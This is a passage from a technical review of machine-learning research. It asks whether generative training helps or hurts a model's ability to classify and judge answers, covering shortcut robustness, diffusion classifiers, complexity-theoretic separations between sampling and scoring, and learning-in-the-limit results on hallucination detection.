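The old pattern of two regimes appears between the diffusion model and the encoder at six layers, but not at one. At 12 layers, the model that performs best with plentiful data is one that also learned to restore text, contrary to what the classic theory implies. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the text steers training towards solutions that generalise better.

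The comparison between the masked model and the encoder is the most useful, because both have the same architecture and attention in both directions, and differ mainly in the loss. However, the masked model trained for 200 passes through the data and the encoder for 30, so some of the difference in their results may come from longer training. The next-token models used a different architecture with causal attention, so their results can't be attributed to the loss alone.

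With few examples, the next-token model generally did worse with the label last than with the label first, and its results varied more. With the full data, it did better with the label last. To test robustness to damaged text, Kasa and colleagues measured what share of the words they could delete before the 12-layer models' F1 scores fell by 10%. The share was 54% for diffusion, 51% for the encoder, 38% for the next-token model with the label first and 34% for the masked model, which was the most accurate on clean text.

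### Shortcuts

Shortcuts are a more common problem than randomly deleted words, which are an artificial test. A shortcut is a feature that goes along with the label in the training data but not everywhere else. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, very few of the men are blond, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair can do well by using signs of gender, but it then fails on blond men.

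*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares the two kinds of classifier on five standard datasets of this sort. The generative classifiers, all trained from scratch, were diffusion models for images and a next-token model for text, with the label placed before the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on ordinary test data and then on the hard part, which is either the group with the lowest accuracy or data from a new source. The discriminative classifiers were trained in the standard way.

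| Dataset | Discriminative: ordinary / hard | Generative: ordinary / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 88.8 / 32.2 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond or not) | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 / 27.5 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier did better on the hard part every time, and it also beat three discriminative methods designed to handle shortcuts. On CelebA, it beat the best of these by only half a point. On CivilComments, the one text dataset, it gained robustness but lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy.

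The most informative experiment for language models trained a single next-token architecture on CivilComments with three different losses. Training on the label alone gave 91.4% accuracy on ordinary data and 35.7% on the worst group. Training on the text and then the label gave 91.7% and 35.4%, while training on the label and then the text gave 79.8% and 61.4%. Learning to predict the text therefore changed the results substantially only when the model had to predict it from the label.

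Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute this to how the loss changes during training. Once a discriminative classifier has found a shortcut that fits most examples, its loss on them is close to zero and they stop affecting the weights. A generative classifier still has to predict every word of those examples, so it keeps learning from them. Gradient measurements on CivilComments fit this account. The discriminative model's gradient on the majority of examples quickly vanished, while the generative model's stayed about level.

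They also built an artificial problem with one reliable feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. A simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after training on only 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had trained on thousands of examples. But when they made the reliable feature noisier, raising its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative classifier became worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard data. The generative classifier's advantage depends on having a feature that indicates the label consistently.

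Theis and colleagues had already shown in theory that a model can classify well without producing good samples. The CelebA diffusion model did this early in training, when it had a balanced accuracy of 90% but its pictures still had obvious flaws.

### Diffusion models as image classifiers

An image diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to a picture, given a label or a description. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned this into a classifier. They add noise to the test image, have the network predict the noise under each candidate label, and choose the label with the smallest average error:

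$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ the image at noise level $t$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. The method uses the error in place of the likelihood, which takes too much computation to calculate. The error varies a lot from one draw of noise to the next, but the difference in error between two labels varies much less, so the method uses the same draws for every label.

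This classifier reached 79.1% accuracy using a model trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the best discriminative model in the comparison reached 81.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, the classifier scored 30.2% and the best discriminative model scored 20.8%. The set's creators chose images that a discriminative network got wrong, which may explain part of that lead. The method showed no special robustness on two other datasets whose images differ from the training data.

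One of their tests, Winoground, is closer to judging. It pairs two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". A model passes when it prefers the right caption for both pictures, which happens 25% of the time by chance. The diffusion classifier, built on Stable Diffusion, passed 38.5% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the better of two contrastive models and 89.5% for people.

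More recent results are mixed. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) tested classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes. The diffusion classifier reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for the best discriminative model, and used about 25,000 times as much computation per image. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes such classifiers as competitive but notes that researchers have hardly examined their biases. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026), further training on preferences for rarer kinds of image raised accuracy by a point or two on several datasets but lowered it on others with noisy labels or several objects per picture.

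Chen and colleagues also built a generative classifier from an autoregressive image model, which predicts an image as a sequence of tokens from coarse to fine. It scored within a percentage point of the diffusion classifier with about 1% of the computation. But on sketches of the same objects it scored 34.0%, while the diffusion classifier scored 53.7% and a standard discriminative network 45.5%. They conclude that the diffusion classifier's robustness probably comes from training on noisy images and not from generative modelling in general.

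That would matter for the choice of pretraining objective, but the evidence is limited. The test used only ten images per class, and the autoregressive model has a separate weakness, since a barely visible change to an image altered 69% of the image's tokens. The result also doesn't explain the CivilComments experiment, where a next-token model trained without noise was the more robust one. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021), an older study of diffusion-type models, found at best slight gains on shifted data, so training on noise doesn't guarantee robustness.

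Chen and colleagues briefly trained their autoregressive model further with a loss that raises an image's likelihood under the right label and penalises high likelihood under a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 88.7%, though accuracy on sketches fell by about a point. The overall gain is consistent with the point that ordinary likelihood training does little to make a model use the label.

### From classifiers to judges

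A judge of open answers is also a classifier. Its input is a question $q$ with an answer $a$, and its label $c$ is "correct" or "wrong". By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{p(\text{correct}\mid q,a)}{p(\text{wrong}\mid q,a)}=\log\frac{p(a\mid q,\text{correct})}{p(a\mid q,\text{wrong})}+\log\frac{p(\text{correct}\mid q)}{p(\text{wrong}\mid q)}$$

A generative judge thus needs two distributions, one for how people write correct answers and one for how they write wrong ones. Answers in pretraining text are seldom labeled correct or wrong, so a pretrained model mostly learns a mixture of the two, $p(a\mid q)$, and they can't be recovered from the mixture alone. The likelihood of an answer is therefore not a generative classifier's score for correctness. Training or prompting supplied the labels in the experiments above, so those results provide little evidence of how well likelihood judges answers.

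Some text does include the label, for instance when a teacher marks an answer or someone on a forum replies that it is wrong. The label usually comes after the answer, so the next-token loss on such text contains the term $-\log p(c\mid q,a)$, which is the discriminative loss. A model that writes "True" or "False" after an answer is predicting in the same order, so it is working as a discriminative classifier even though people call it generative. The closest match above is the next-token model with the label last, which on CivilComments was no less accurate than the purely discriminative model and no more robust.

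One can also treat the answer itself as the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak look at reasoning tasks this way and suggest scoring the question given each candidate answer. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(q\mid a)\;\propto\;\frac{p(a\mid q)}{p(a)}$$

for a fixed question. This is essentially the baseline correction of Holtzman and colleagues, which had mixed results. It doesn't add any information about which answers are correct.

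Naive Bayes learns quickly, but this advantage does not carry over to judging. The usual argument for it assumes that the features are independent and that a fixed share of them carry information about the label. The second assumption is plausible for topic or sentiment, which affect words throughout a text, but a right and a wrong proof may differ in a single sign. Suppose a 300-token solution contains one wrong digit, and that this digit is three times as likely in wrong solutions as in correct ones. It contributes $\ln 3\approx1.1$ to the log-odds. If the model's estimate for each of the other tokens has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, those errors add up to a standard deviation of about 1.7, which is enough to hide the evidence from the digit.

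The robustness of generative classifiers is doubtful for the same reason. That robustness disappeared in the artificial problem when the reliable feature became noisy, and correctness is probably a noisy feature for any model that can't fully check the answer. The danger of shortcuts carries over, though, because a scoring layer trained on labelled answers is an ordinary discriminative classifier. It can learn to reward whatever tends to accompany correct answers in its training data, such as a confident tone. A generative judge could still be good even if it generates poor samples, because it only has to compare probabilities.

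The best argument that next-token training harms judgment is a looser version of Ng and Jordan's first result. If a network is too small to model everything, the weights that best predict text may not be the ones that best predict verdicts. The one-layer models of Kasa and colleagues fit this, since only the discriminative encoder kept improving as the data grew. But their 12-layer masked models beat the encoder, and learning to predict the text did not harm Li, Kumar and Pathak's model when the label came last. The harm appears only in very small networks in these tests, but the labels were fairly easy, and checking a hard proof could strain the capacity of a much larger network.

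## Sampling and scoring as separate computational abilities

A network of limited size may sample well but still judge badly. Learning theorists have studied a more exact version of this problem, in which a program can sample from a distribution in polynomial time but can't compute its probabilities in polynomial time, or the other way round. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

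### Generators and evaluators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) defines the two abilities separately. A generator turns random bits into strings, so that each string comes up with the right frequency. An evaluator takes a string and returns its probability. A learning algorithm sees samples from an unknown distribution and has to build a generator or an evaluator whose distribution has a small divergence from the true one.

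Their main example is a circuit of OR gates. Each gate takes at most $k$ hidden bits as input and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and gates can share inputs. In a small case, fair coin flips set three hidden bits $u$, $v$ and $w$, and the two outputs are "$u$ or $v$" and "$v$ or $w$". Sampling takes three coin flips. Finding the probability of the output 11 requires counting the hidden settings that produce it. There are four with $v=1$ and one with $v=0$ and $u=w=1$, so the probability is 5/8.

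With 300 hidden bits there are about $10^{90}$ settings, and there is probably no general shortcut. The probability that every output is 1 is the share of settings that satisfy a list of conditions like "$u$ or $v$". Counting these settings is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Kearns and colleagues add a third input to each gate that can switch its condition off. This gives them a single circuit of each size whose probabilities are #P-hard to compute.

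Yet an algorithm can reconstruct the whole circuit from samples, as long as $k$ is small. A gate with two inputs outputs 0 a quarter of the time, so the frequency of zeros gives the number of inputs. In the example, both outputs are 0 an eighth of the time, so the two gates have three different inputs between them and must share one. If they shared none, the frequency would be a sixteenth. Kearns and colleagues prove that such frequencies, measured for small groups of gates, are enough to work out all the connections one gate at a time. The learner then has a perfect generator, which fully specifies the distribution, but it still can't compute the probabilities.

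Running a generator many times and counting how often a string comes up gives a rough estimate of the string's probability. This works for a short answer with a probability of 0.3, but not for a long proof with a probability of $10^{-50}$.

Even when a distribution has a small evaluator, a learner may be unable to find it. Kearns and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose flips are encoded as numbers. Let $N$ be the product of two primes, say 21. Heads produces a random square modulo 21 (1, 4 or 16), and tails produces one of those squares times 5, modulo 21 (5, 20 or 17). For very large $N$, nobody knows a fast way to tell the two groups apart without the prime factors, so a learner can't estimate the coin's bias or build an evaluator. But it can store its samples, pick one at random and multiply it by a random square. The result stays in the same group (20 × 4 = 80, which is 17 modulo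 21), so new samples come out with nearly the right bias even though the learner can't tell heads from tails.

### Scoring without sampling

Scoring can also be feasible when sampling is not. *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor) gives a class of distributions for which an algorithm can learn an evaluator, but finding a generator is infeasible. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) explains that public information is enough to compute any string's probability in this class, while producing new samples requires inverting a cryptographic function, which is probably intractable without a secret key.

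Digital signatures are a similar case. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Suppose every message has exactly one valid signature and all signed messages are equally likely. An evaluator then only has to check the signature and return a fixed probability if it is valid or zero if it is not. Generating new signed messages without the secret key would require forging signatures.

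De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*, use signature schemes to prove a similar result for ordinary logical formulas. The learner sees random solutions to an unknown list of conditions, each on at most three yes-or-no variables, and has to produce more solutions. Under a plausible cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can do this in much less than exponential time. Algorithms can quickly learn to label random strings as solutions or non-solutions of such formulas, but this doesn't necessarily mean they can recognize solutions they can't produce. De and colleagues point out that if solutions are rare, a learner can do well at labelling by always answering "no", although its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

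So neither ability implies the other in general. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao notes that individual cases give conflicting evidence about which is harder to learn, so he studies very broad classes that contain all the hard ones. He compares learning to generate with learning to label, since labelling is closer to judging than computing probabilities is. He proves that if learning to label is hard, then learning to generate is hard too, provided an efficient program can produce the examples. An all-purpose method for learning generators would therefore also give a method for learning labels. The result doesn't imply that every good generator is a good judge, and Xiao also gives specific classes where generating is easy to learn and labelling is hard.

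The theorems hold only for unlimited families of problems and under limits on computation. With unlimited time, one could turn any generator into an evaluator by running it on every possible string of random bits and counting how often each output appears. Tewari also notes that some current image models, such as generative adversarial networks, produce images but provide no way to compute their probabilities. A next-token model can both sample and score, so the limits on computation instead restrict which distributions it can represent.

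### Four families of models

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) compares model families by three useful properties. A family is compact if its number of parameters grows at most polynomially with string length. Scoring is efficient if the model can compute a string's score in polynomial time, even if the scores don't add up to 1. Sampling is efficient if the model can draw whole strings in polynomial time. No family in the comparison has all three properties and can also represent everything one might want.

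| Family | Compact? | Cheap scoring? | Cheap sampling? | Sets of strings it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some of those that are quick to check, but not all |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | All that are quick to check |
| Latent-variable | Yes | No | Yes | All whose members have a proof that is quick to check |
| Lookup | No | Yes | Yes | Any |

Here, a model represents a set of strings if it gives positive probability to exactly those strings, which are called its support. A latent-variable model writes some hidden text before the visible text. A lookup model stores the answers in a table that grows exponentially with string length. Models that search a large text collection while they write are slightly like lookup models.

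The limit on next-token models comes from logical formulas. Take the set of all strings that consist of a formula followed by a solution, such as

$$(A_1\text{ or not }A_2\text{ or }A_3)\text{ and }(A_1\text{ or not }A_4)$$

followed by 1101, which sets the four variables to true, true, false and true. Checking such a string is easy, because one only has to put the values into the formula. An energy-based model can therefore give valid strings a finite energy and all others an infinite one.

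A next-token model must choose the first bit of a solution before generating the rest, and it may give 1 a positive probability only if some solution starts with 1. To test whether a formula $\varphi$ has a solution, we can introduce a new first variable $B$ and add "or not $B$" to every condition in $\varphi$. The new formula always has a solution, since setting $B$ to 0 satisfies every condition, but it has one with $B=1$ only if $\varphi$ has a solution. We could therefore tell whether $\varphi$ has a solution by checking whether a next-token model with the right support gives $B=1$ a positive probability.

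Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution. It is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Lin and colleagues assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, as most complexity theorists believe. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time program can solve SAT, even with a polynomial-size hint for each input length. The hints correspond to trained weights, so the result holds however much data and computation go into training. They also prove that, for some distributions, no such program can approximate the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. These include some distributions that give every string a positive probability.

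Their theorem about rankings seems more worrying for judging. Any compact next-token model that gives every valid string a positive probability must also give some invalid string at least as much probability as some valid one. But the two strings may contain different formulas, whereas a judge usually compares answers to the same question.

A next-token model can make that comparison perfectly. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes a model that writes a random bit for each of a formula's $m$ variables and then checks the result. The model ends the string there if the bits are a solution, and otherwise writes one more random symbol first. A string of $m$ bits followed immediately by the end marker therefore has probability $2^{-m}$ if the bits are a solution and 0 if they aren't. These probabilities identify every solution, but the model can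 only produce one by guessing. For a formula with 50 variables and one solution, it would need about $10^{15}$ attempts on average.

Finding this model's most probable output is still NP-hard, because that output is a solution whenever one exists. A next-token model can therefore be excellent at evaluating answers without that ability helping it find good ones. Training might not produce this ability, however, because a model trained only on correct solutions can predict the end marker without checking them.

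It is unclear how often these limits matter for real text. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most quickly checkable sets are beyond compact next-token models, or only unusual ones. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, call the hard distributions artificial. They built a model that samples several possible continuations and reads them before it predicts the next token. On distributions based on 50 random formulas, a four-layer lookahead model had an average loss of 0.476 per token, compared with 0.486 for an ordinary four-layer model. An ordinary five-layer model also reached 0.476, so in this test adding a layer helped about as much as looking ahead.

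### Models that reason before they answer

A model that reasons before it answers resembles the latent-variable family. It writes a trace $z$ and then an answer $y$, and the reader usually cares only about the answer. Its probability is a sum over every trace that could have come first:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Each term takes little compute, but there are far too many to add up. The OR-gate circuits have the same structure, with the hidden bits as the trace and the outputs as the answer. Someone who wants the probability of a reasoning model's final answer has to estimate it, for example by sampling many traces and averaging $p(y\mid x,z)$. If only rare traces lead to the answer, this estimate requires very many samples.

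In exchange, the model can represent distributions that a compact next-token model without hidden text can't. For example, it can write a random solution and then a formula which that solution satisfies. If the solution is hidden, the visible output is always a satisfiable formula, and every satisfiable formula is possible. No compact energy-based model could give positive scores to exactly these formulas, because it would have to solve SAT.

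But this extra power doesn't let the model quickly solve every formula a user puts in the prompt. In the example, the model chose the solution before the formula existed. If the formula comes first, a trace of polynomial length gives the model only a polynomial amount of computation, and by the same assumption that isn't enough for the hardest formulas. A trace can still help a lot on easier problems, because the model can work through steps it couldn't fit into predicting a single token.

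Lin and colleagues show that hidden text adds no power if it comes after the visible text. So an explanation written after a verdict of "True" or "False" can't improve the verdict, but reasoning written before it might. When the model reasons first, the probability of "True" is also a sum over reasoning traces, so reading it after one trace gives only one sample of the model's judgment.

### An exact translation between the two kinds of model

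Blondel and colleagues prove that next-token and energy-based models are equivalent, and they give a formula for translating one kind into the other. This result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. An example with two-token strings shows how the translation works.

Suppose an energy-based model gives the four possible strings these weights, where a weight is $\exp(-E)$:

| String | Weight | Probability |
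|---|---|---|
| aa | 6 | 0.6 |
| ab | 1 | 0.1 |
| ba | 2 | 0.2 |
| bb | 1 | 0.1 |

A next-token model of the same distribution must start with "a" with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and with "b" with probability 0.3. The second token is "a" with probability 6/7 after "a" and 2/3 after "b". Multiplying the probabilities of the two tokens gives the original probability of each string, such as 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 for "aa".

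The network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Here the logits for the first token can be $\ln 7\approx1.95$ for "a" and $\ln 3\approx1.10$ for "b". The 7 is the sum of the weights of "aa" and "ab", so the logit for the first token already contains a sum over everything that could follow. In general,

$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+\log\sum_{y'}\exp q(sy,y')$$

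where $s$ is the text so far, $q(s,y)$ is the logit for adding token $y$, and $r(s,y)$ is the part of the energy-based score that belongs to this token. The scores $r$ add up to the negative energy of the whole string. If the model gives a score only to complete strings, $r$ is zero for the first token and the whole logit comes from the sum over futures. For the last token there is no future, so that sum drops out.

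This also means that a next-token model's logits for one string depend on the weights of other strings. If the weight of "ab" rises from 1 to 8, the energy-based model's score for "aa" stays the same. But the next-token model has to raise the probability of starting with "a" from 0.70 to 0.82 and change the probabilities of the tokens that follow "a".

Converting a next-token model into an energy-based one takes little computation, because it only requires subtracting, for each token, the logarithm of the sum at the next position. The reverse conversion requires summing over all possible futures, which grow exponentially in number with length. Training doesn't need to compute that sum explicitly. Blondel and colleagues prove that if both models can be arbitrary functions, maximum-likelihood training has the same lowest possible loss for both. In their experiments with tiny models, where they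 could compute the full sum, the two losses stayed close throughout training and reached the same minimum.

They also bound the effect of imperfect logits. The divergence between the two distributions is at most $2T$ times the largest error in any logit, where $T$ is the maximum answer length. For answers of up to 100 tokens and logit errors of at most 0.01, the divergence is at most 2 nats.

### Equal as functions, unequal under limits

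The two papers are compatible because Blondel and colleagues ask whether a suitable function exists, and Lin and colleagues ask whether a compact network can compute it. For strings that combine a formula with a solution, the sum over futures after the solution's first bit is the total weight of all solutions that start with that bit, which is zero exactly when no solution does. The translation formula therefore gives the correct logit, but computing it would solve SAT. Blondel and colleagues show that a causal transformer can approximate the logits for any fixed energy-based model, but that result doesn't establish how large the transformer must be as the strings get longer.

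The paper acknowledges that a next-token network has to learn both the score of each token and the sum over all possible continuations, using only earlier text. An energy-based network has to learn only the score, and it can look at the whole string in both directions. The paper leaves open how much harder the next-token network's task is to learn.

Good sampling requires the sum over futures, but ranking complete answers does not. In the example, a next-token model could choose both tokens by fair coin flips and then end the string with a probability proportional to the string's weight. It would end "aa" with probability 1, "ba" with probability 1/3, and "ab" and "bb" with probability 1/6 each. If it doesn't end the string, it continues with meaningless text. The finished strings "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" then have probabilities in the correct ratio, 6 : 1 : 2 : 1, without the model summing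 over any futures. The same method works for any bounded score that is quick to compute, at least for answers of equal length.

This model gives 58% of its probability to meaningless strings, and its next-token loss is 0.88 nats per string above the minimum, so training would push it towards learning the sums. That could make next-token training worse for judgment, because a network of limited size may use capacity to predict how a string will continue, which a judge of complete answers doesn't need to do. This mechanism is plausible, but neither paper measures whether it harms judgment in practice.

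The sums may also help with some kinds of judging, such as deciding whether a half-finished solution is worth continuing, because they give the total weight on its possible completions. But a pretrained model can put a lot of weight on a common mistake, which can make a bad start look promising.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

People sometimes argue that models should be better at judging than producing because checking a solution is easier than finding one. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Xiao describes a common way of explaining it, which is that if P equalled NP, a computer could compose pleasing music about as easily as it could recognise it. Most computer scientists think P and NP are different, and SAT is the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check but probably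 hard to find.

But this claim is about the best possible programs for a problem, and it would hold whatever loss people used to train their models. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, involves no training. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) describes Lean's core as a hand-built energy function that gives valid proofs zero energy and invalid ones infinite energy. A fast checker can exist without a network having learned one. Whether a network learns one depends on its training data, loss and size, and even if it does, a particular readout may not detect it.

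The argument also applies only to problems whose solutions are quick to check. Checking that 47 × 86 is 4,042 takes about as much work as calculating the product, and a claim that a formula has no solution may have no short proof to check. Evaluating can be harder than producing when it means computing a probability, as with the OR gates.

How hard it is to produce something also depends on the order in which its parts are produced. Finding a solution to a given formula can be extremely hard, but it is easy to choose a solution first and then write a formula that it satisfies. A teacher can write an exam question the same way. If the question then appears before the answer in the training text, a next-token model has to learn the harder task of finding the answer from the question, even though the writer started with the answer.

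When a model checks Sudoku grids better than it solves them, the reason may simply be that Sudoku is easier to check than to solve. A model trained with another loss would face the same difference in difficulty.

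## Whether judging can be learned from correct examples alone

Whether a network learns to check answers depends partly on its training text. People wrote most of that text without marking which statements are wrong. The strongest theoretical argument that pretraining favours producing over judging starts from this lack of labels. A learner that sees only correct examples can learn to produce new ones, but often can't learn to recognise errors.

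### Learning in the limit

The argument builds on a game that Gold introduced in 1967 to study how anyone could learn a language from examples. The game has a list of candidate languages, each a set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one of them, $K$, and reads out its strings in any order, as long as every string in $K$ eventually comes up. After each string, the learner guesses which language the opponent picked. The learner gets no feedback but has unlimited computing time. It identifies $K$ in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on.

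*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a collection of candidate languages, each of which is a set of integers. One candidate is the set of all integers. For each integer $i$, there is also a candidate containing the integers from $-i$ upward. Suppose the opponent has read out 3, −2, 10 and −5. The language could be the integers from −5 upward, from −6 upward, or from −1,000 upward, or it could be the set of all integers.

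The learner can easily name a new valid number by adding 1 to the largest number so far, because the result, 11, belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. But identifying the language is impossible. Angluin proved in 1980 that a learner can identify the languages in a collection exactly when each language has a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of the language. The integers from −5 upward have the tell-tale −5, because every candidate that contains −5 also contains everything above it. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member, say −1,000, and the integers from −1,000 upward contain the whole finite set but not all the integers.

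Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that generation is always possible in this game. For any list of infinite languages, even an endless one, an algorithm exists that produces only new, valid strings from some point on. The algorithm arranges candidate languages in a chain, each contained in the one before, and draws its strings from a small one so that they stay valid.

A generator can play safe like this because it picks its own strings, while a judge has to rule on strings that someone else picked. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) turned judging into a version of the same game. The opponent also picks a set $G$, representing everything a language model might output, and the learner can ask whether any given string is in $G$. From some point on, the learner has to say correctly whether $G$ contains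 anything outside $K$. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when the languages are identifiable.

The integers show why detection fails. Let $G$ be all the integers, and let the opponent read out the numbers from 0 upward. The learner must eventually say that $G$ contains errors, because otherwise it would be wrong if $K$ were the integers from 0 upward. Once it does, the opponent reads out −1 and continues upward until the learner reports errors again, then reads out −2, and so on. If the learner ever stops reporting errors, it is wrong about the language at that stage. If it never stops, the opponent reads out every integer, so $G$ has no errors and the learner is wrong infinitely often.

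The general proof works in both directions. A learner that has identified $K$ can compare it with $G$ string by string. A learner with a working detector can identify $K$ by running the detector on each candidate in place of $G$. It eventually uses the examples to rule out every candidate that lacks some string in $K$, and the detector to rule out every candidate that contains strings outside $K$.

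Detection becomes possible for every list of languages if the opponent reads out all strings and labels each one "right" or "wrong". The learner reports errors once it finds a string in $G$ labeled "wrong". For example, if $K$ is the integers from −5 upward and $G$ contains −6, the learner can report errors once it sees the label on −6.

Neither result applies easily to actual judges. The impossibility depends on $G$ being infinite. To judge a single number, such as −1,000, the learner can say "wrong" until the number appears among the examples and "valid" afterwards. This rule is right in the limit but useless until then. The positive result assumes that every error eventually appears with a label, so the detector can look errors up and never has to generalise. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs.

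The impossibility applies to any learner that sees only correct examples, whether or not it predicts the next token. Masked or diffusion training on the same text would therefore face the same limit.

### The cost of covering everything

The generator that always adds 1 to the largest number never produces anything below the smallest example. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied generators that must have breadth, meaning they can produce every valid string not among the examples. They proved that a generator that writes one token at a time can have breadth without making errors only if the languages are identifiable. One can check whether such a generator is able to produce a given string, and if it had breadth and made no errors, this check would perfectly judge which strings are valid.

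Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that no generator can meet even a weaker requirement on the integers, one that allows finitely many errors and counts the strings the generator produced earlier towards covering the language. Kalavasis and colleagues show that drawing the examples at random doesn't help in general either. However, adding wrong examples, labelled as wrong, makes breadth without errors possible for every list of languages.

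Breadth matters here because the pretraining loss requires it. If a model gives zero probability to a text that occurs in the data, its loss is infinite, whereas giving a little probability to wrong texts barely raises the loss. Next-token training therefore favours a broad generator over the safe, narrow one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and for broad generators, producing without errors is as hard as judging. This greatly weakens the argument that pretraining favours producing. The advantage may return later, when developers narrow the output, for example by sampling only from the most probable tokens.

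These theorems count a generator as a failure if it can make any error. An ordinary language model gives every token nonzero probability, so it always fails by that standard. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a more realistic requirement, where the generator may keep making errors forever as long as they occur in at most a fixed share of its steps. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation for judges, which would only have to determine whether the share of errors exceeds some threshold.

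### Turning a generator into a judge

Kalai and colleagues appear to have proved the opposite, that producing valid text is harder than judging it. Their judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of wrong texts. Suppose it is wrong on 20% of an even mix of valid texts and random errors, there are 0.005 valid texts for every wrong one, and the miscalibration $\delta$ is 0.01. Their bound then becomes

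$$\text{error rate in generating}\;\ge\;2\cdot0.20-0.005-0.01\;=\;0.385$$

The model must produce errors at least 38.5% of the time.

Because half the texts in the mix are valid and half are wrong, the judge's error rate is the average of the share of wrong texts it accepts and the share of valid texts it rejects. The second share weights each valid text by how often it occurs.

Each wrong text that the judge accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so if the judge accepts 10% of the wrong texts, the model writes those texts more than 10% of the time. The share of valid texts that the judge rejects is, to within $\delta$, the total probability that the model gives to all texts at or below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, where $V$ is the set of valid texts, and wrong texts account for the rest. Adding the probabilities of wrong texts above and below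 the threshold gives the inequality.

If $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to keep $\delta$ small. Training calibrates a model's confidence for the same reason.

The inequality is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't tell a stranger's real birthday from the 364 other dates, so it misjudges statements about birthdays and must also write false ones. Kalai and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

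Kalai's and Karbasi's results are compatible because they concern different data and different guarantees. In Karbasi's game, an opponent chooses the order of the examples and the outputs to judge, and the judge must eventually stop making mistakes about an infinite set. Kalai and colleagues measure how often a judge is wrong on average when the errors it must detect are random, so a judge that is wrong 5% of the time still counts as good.

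The two groups also mean different things by "harder". Karbasi and colleagues compare the best possible algorithm for each task, and the generating algorithm can produce a narrow range of outputs. Kalai and colleagues compare two error rates of a single model fitted to the whole distribution of text. They mention that a model that only writes "I don't know" never makes an error. The judge taken from this model rejects almost every valid text, so it is wrong on about half the mix. But $\delta$ is then close to 1, and the bound becomes roughly $2\cdot0.5-1=0$. A narrow generator can therefore avoid errors without containing a good judge, just as in the game.

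The factor of 2 depends on having many possible wrong answers. For questions with $C$ options and one correct answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in generating is at least $2(1-1/C)$ times that of the best judge of this kind. With two options the factor is 1, so the bound no longer implies that producing is harder than judging.

The inequality holds for any model that assigns probabilities to texts, however it was trained. Like the impossibility theorem, it isn't specific to next-token models.

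### Negative examples in ordinary text

The argument from correct examples assumes that pretraining supplies no negative examples, which is only partly true. A next-token model turns its raw scores $z_v$ for the tokens into probabilities $p_v$ with a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. If the text continues with token $x$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbf 1[v=x]$$

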